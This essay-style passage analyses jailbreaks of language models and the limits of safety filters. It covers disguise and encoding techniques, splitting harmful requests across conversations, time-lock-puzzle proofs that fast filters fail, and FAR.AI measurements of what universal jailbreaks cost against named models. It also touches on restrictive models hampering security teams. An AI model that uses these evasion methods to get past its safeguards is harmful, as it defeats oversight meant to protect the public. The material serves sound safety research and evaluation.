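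Even so, the logs are evidence of a real weakness in the argument, because a filter that reads the request perfectly still can't check a claim of permission. This matters less when almost nobody has a good reason to want the information. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI technical report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to write requests about weapons and cyberattacks that almost nobody would have a good reason to make. They left out requests that were harmful only because of a stated purpose. Someone who asks how to get a gun for a mass shooting, for example, can drop the purpose and ask how to get a gun.

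Two outside specialists rated each of the 180 requests. They largely agreed about biology, nuclear and radiological material, and cyberattacks, but agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures can have industrial or educational uses. The agreement on cyberattacks is consistent with the Talos logs, because the team had chosen requests with few legitimate uses, while many people in the logs asked for things a real tester might need.

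A provider could refuse all such requests, but Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, another Talos article, that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

### The marks a disguise leaves

The claim that a disguise makes an attack easier to detect is strongest for prompts that many people reuse. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well, because companies block the ones that circulate widely, so they rewrote each technique in new words. A detector trained on an old prompt may recognise its wording but miss the same technique in different words.

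Disguising a prompt more heavily can also stop the target model from understanding it. Timm and colleagues applied at most one encoding or similar transformation to each prompt, because chains of them tended to produce text that the model couldn't parse. An attacker therefore has to stay within the capability window, where the disguise is hard enough to mislead the filter but easy enough for the model to follow. The window is wide when a small filter guards a large model, and much narrower when the filter can interpret text as well as the model can.

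In a fluent, persuasive prompt, the only sign of an attack may be a mismatch between the request and the reason given for it. Some honest users explain themselves badly and can produce the same mismatch.

Xin and colleagues acknowledge that stealthier attacks lasted longer in their filter experiments, but reply that some filter still caught them. The two filters they name, Prompt Guard and o3, also had the highest false positive rates, which weakens this reply. Their example of a stealthy attack, ReNeLLM, hardly ever got past Llama Guard on GPT-4o, while PAIR did so about half the time. A prompt that gets past one filter because it looks natural can still be easy for another to detect.

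A feature helps a filter detect attacks only if harmless messages seldom have it. Base64 is rare in ordinary chats, so an operator might accept some false alarms to flag it. Role-play and claims about the user's job are common. As attackers drop the rarer features, the filter has to rely on ones that many harmless messages share, and its false positive rate rises.

### Answers that the attacker can read

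An attacker who wants instructions needs an answer that someone can follow, however strange the prompt is, so an attack can be easier to detect in the answer than in the prompt. In attacks on GPT-4 Turbo using CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task, Xin and colleagues' Llama Guard filter flagged 39% of the prompts but 77% of the answers.

The details that make an answer useful are also the ones a filter can look for. Timm and colleagues labelled answers by hand, and counted an answer to a technical request as a jailbreak only if it gave specific methods, quantities, materials or steps that an expert could check. Vague or hedged answers didn't count, even if they began by agreeing to help. An attacker could ask for less detail to avoid the filter, but the answer would then be less useful.

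The same study shows how hard such answers can be to recognise. Its automated judge missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people had identified, including a third of those in biology, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. The judge was given the attacker's goal and a list of harmful details that a full answer might contain, which an output filter would lack. But the researchers had also set it to be cautious, so it counted an answer as a success only if the answer passed three tests, for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. A filter with a lower threshold would miss fewer harmful answers but stop more harmless ones.

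Some answers are harmful only in combination. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Its individual functions can be harmless, and a user can ask for them in separate conversations, so a filter could classify every answer correctly and still not stop the user from assembling ransomware. The user has to know how the parts fit together or learn it from the model. This limits who can use the method, and it fits Talos's finding that skilled users achieved far more than novices.

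Splitting a project in this way is not a single-turn jailbreak, because no single message asks for the whole harmful project. But dual-use answers are a problem even in a single turn. A program that tests one's own server can also attack someone else's, and its text may be identical in both cases. Even when the program is in plain text, an output filter can have no basis for deciding whether to block it.

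An attacker can also ask for an encoded answer, but in a single-turn attack that instruction normally has to appear in the same message. A filter like Anthropic's exchange classifier can then read the instruction alongside the answer. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's hidden reasoning, which may show that the model is complying with an unsafe request even when the final answer is encoded or translated.

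### What theory says about filters

Two groups have tried to prove that filters have limits that better training can't remove. Their results are correct under their assumptions, but those results rule out less than a reader might conclude from the summaries.

Glukhov and colleagues first consider filters that check programs. By Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether the program has a given behaviour, unless every program has that behaviour or none does. No filter can therefore correctly sort all possible programs into safe and malicious. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines. A practical filter can also block the programs it can't classify, although it will then block some harmless ones.

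Their other result concerns encoded answers, and it holds for texts of limited length. It needs three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes.
- The user may know how to reverse a transformation that the filter has never seen.
- If a text is forbidden, its encoded version is forbidden too whenever the user can decode it.

Suppose the provider permits some texts and forbids others. Take any permitted text y and any forbidden text x. There is a reversible rule that turns x into y, for example one that swaps the two and leaves everything else alone. If the model gives the answer y, it might be x in code, so the filter has to forbid y as well. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text. Writing P for the set of permitted texts and Σⁿ for all texts up to length n, the conclusion is

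P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

so the provider must forbid everything or permit everything.

The proof treats the mere possibility that a text hides harmful content as a reason to block it. A paragraph about pruning roses could in principle encode a recipe for explosives under some rule, but a filter that estimates probabilities would sensibly let it through. The proof also considers a filter without access to the rule, but if the rule is in the user's message, a filter that reads both that message and the model's answer can try to apply it. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the user can write the rule as a program whose effect is hard to determine without running it, which makes the problem difficult again but not impossible in every case.

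In the later work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study input filters that are weaker than the model they protect. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model. They consider this realistic because an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. They also assume that the filter can't examine the model's internals once it is in service.

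Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for quickly locking a message that others can open only after a long computation. A model with enough time to solve the puzzle can read an instruction hidden inside it, but a faster filter cannot. A block of cryptographic text would look suspicious, so the proof hides the puzzle in the random choices a text generator makes as it picks words. In this idealised setting, no fast filter can distinguish the resulting prompt from any other prompt from the same generator.

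The next table compares the assumptions behind the main results.

| Result | Main assumptions | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, on programs | Unlimited memory; the filter must be right about every program | A perfect filter for what programs do |
| Glukhov and colleagues, on encoded answers | The model can apply any reversible rule; the user may know one that the filter doesn't | A perfect output filter based on meaning |
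| Ball and colleagues, on prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist; the filter is much faster than the model; someone has built a suitable model | A guarantee that fast input filters work for every model |
| Ball and colleagues, on answers | Time-lock puzzles exist; harm is very hard to recognise; someone has built a suitable model | A guarantee that efficient output filters work for every model and every kind of harm |

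The result about answers is stronger in one respect, because it covers filters that run longer than the model. But it depends on a definition of harm constructed so that nobody can recognise the harm efficiently from the text. Ball and colleagues note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to determine. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Harm seems much easier to determine in detailed instructions for a known weapon.

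Both proofs show that suitable models exist, but not that today's chatbots behave this way. Ball and colleagues call the model in their main proof contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack, though we can't tell from it how many of the attacks people actually send will get through.

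The proofs' assumptions also exclude some existing defences. An activation probe reads the model's internals, which the proofs assume a filter can't do. An operator can also use a filter as capable as the model, though this costs more per message. Xin and colleagues did this when they used o3 to screen prompts for much weaker models. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters entirely outside the model, and their results support that if "safety" means a guarantee.

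### The cost of deceiving both

Finding a prompt that deceives both the model and the filter must be at least as hard as finding one that deceives the model, whether or not it deceives the filter, because any prompt that deceives both also deceives the model. The extra difficulty may be large or almost zero.

Suppose an attacker tries prompts at random. Let p be the chance that a prompt gets a harmful answer from the unprotected model, and let q be the chance that such a prompt also passes the filter. The filter raises the average number of tries needed for a success from 1/p to 1/(pq). If p is 50% and q is 10%, the average rises from 2 to 20. If q is instead 90%, because the filter tends to miss the same prompts as the model, the average rises only to about 2.2.

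*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that detectors relying on different signals are harder to evade together than one stronger detector of a single kind. Adding layers that share a weakness does little to make attacks harder. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, describes this problem in its title as "3 Rings, One Blind Spot".

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues reported how much these searches cost for complete systems. They collected 67 known techniques, including fictional settings, false authority, encodings and fixed follow-up questions, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced tester chose. Most of the resulting attacks are single-turn jailbreaks, but those with a follow-up question are not.

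The target models received the attacks through their developers' interfaces, with whatever safeguards the developers had in place. A combination that worked on at least four of eight requests in a domain was then tested on 24 others. If it worked on at least half of those, it was tested on all 72 requests in the domain. It counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72.

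| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

At these rates, someone drawing combinations at random would need to try about 16 to find one that works on Grok 4.5, and about 56 to find one that works on Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three quarters of the expert's choices, however, were universal jailbreaks for at least one domain on Grok 4.5, and nearly half were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that a person could find the building blocks of some working attacks in about fifteen minutes of ordinary web searching.

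### What the prices measure

The two low prices are the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also give a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

In this version, the attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimate gives near-copies of the same idea less weight than separate discoveries. Leaving out biology, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The Gemini figures are above the "under $300" in FAR.AI's announcement, and the figure for cyberattacks is nearly twice that. The announcement also gives $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, compared with $206 in this more careful estimate.

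The $14,000 figure is a minimum, because the team found no universal jailbreaks among the 1,000 combinations it tested and so could not divide the cost by the number of successes. If a share u of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none among 1,000 would be (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when u is about 0.3%. It is therefore unlikely that more than about three combinations in a thousand work, and the team converted this limit into the minimum cost.

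The $14,200 lower bound is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The random search found nothing in any of these cases, so the figure seems to reflect how much the team tested rather than how strong each model is. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak among these combinations. The bound also applies only to people who search this way, and someone with a better idea might spend less.

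The results fit the claim that deceiving a layered system takes a lot of effort, but they don't isolate the effect of filters. The team tested each system as a whole, so the model's own refusals and the filters both contributed. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic had used its classifiers with a released model since May 2025, and OpenAI had used layered safeguards since July 2025.

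The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many as Grok 4.3. Better general refusal training would probably have helped in every domain, so the change looks like protection aimed at biology, though the report doesn't establish what the developer changed.

The low prices are evidence against calling known techniques brittle in general. Hosted models usually have some protection besides safety training, yet combinations of public techniques worked reliably on two of the four models. Either those two had weak filters in most domains, or the attacks got past their filters. The counts may be too low, because the automated judge missed many jailbreaks. But the researchers didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some successes may have been of little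 use.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The testers did not revise any of these attacks in response to the system they faced. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which are revised in this way, because running them against every request would have cost too much. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, including thirteen from an older branch of machine-learning security examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

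An adaptive attacker can always fall back on a fixed prompt. With the same number of tries, the best adaptive attack therefore does at least as well as the best fixed one:

S_adaptive ≥ S_fixed

A fixed test can show that a defence is poor, but not that it is good. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that such tests can overestimate security. FAR.AI likewise calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

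A particular prompt is brittle if a filter stops it, but a method of producing prompts is brittle only if the filter keeps stopping them after the attacker learns which attempts failed. Most of the evidence for brittleness concerns particular prompts, or searches for prompts that deceive the model that were not designed to get past the filter.

Defenders can reply that adapting takes time and skill. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, Davies reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Computer Weekly reports a similar rise, from minutes to several hours, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. But every system Davies describes eventually failed, and attackers still succeed at a high rate despite progress on defences, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

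According to Davies, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). The gains came from engineering work on the safeguards. This is consistent with independent checks mattering, and a developer who adds a more capable model without better safeguards would probably gain little extra protection.

Seven hours is a serious obstacle for someone with one harmful question, who may give up or look elsewhere. It is a smaller obstacle for a group that can share a universal jailbreak or reuse it for hundreds of questions. For such a group, how long the jailbreak keeps working matters as much as how long it took to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way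 to report one.

Attackers can also change models. One person in the Talos logs spent a long time trying to get a model to look for weaknesses in Telegram apps, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work without refusing. Strong filters had made the first service harder to attack, but the uncensored model required no jailbreak.
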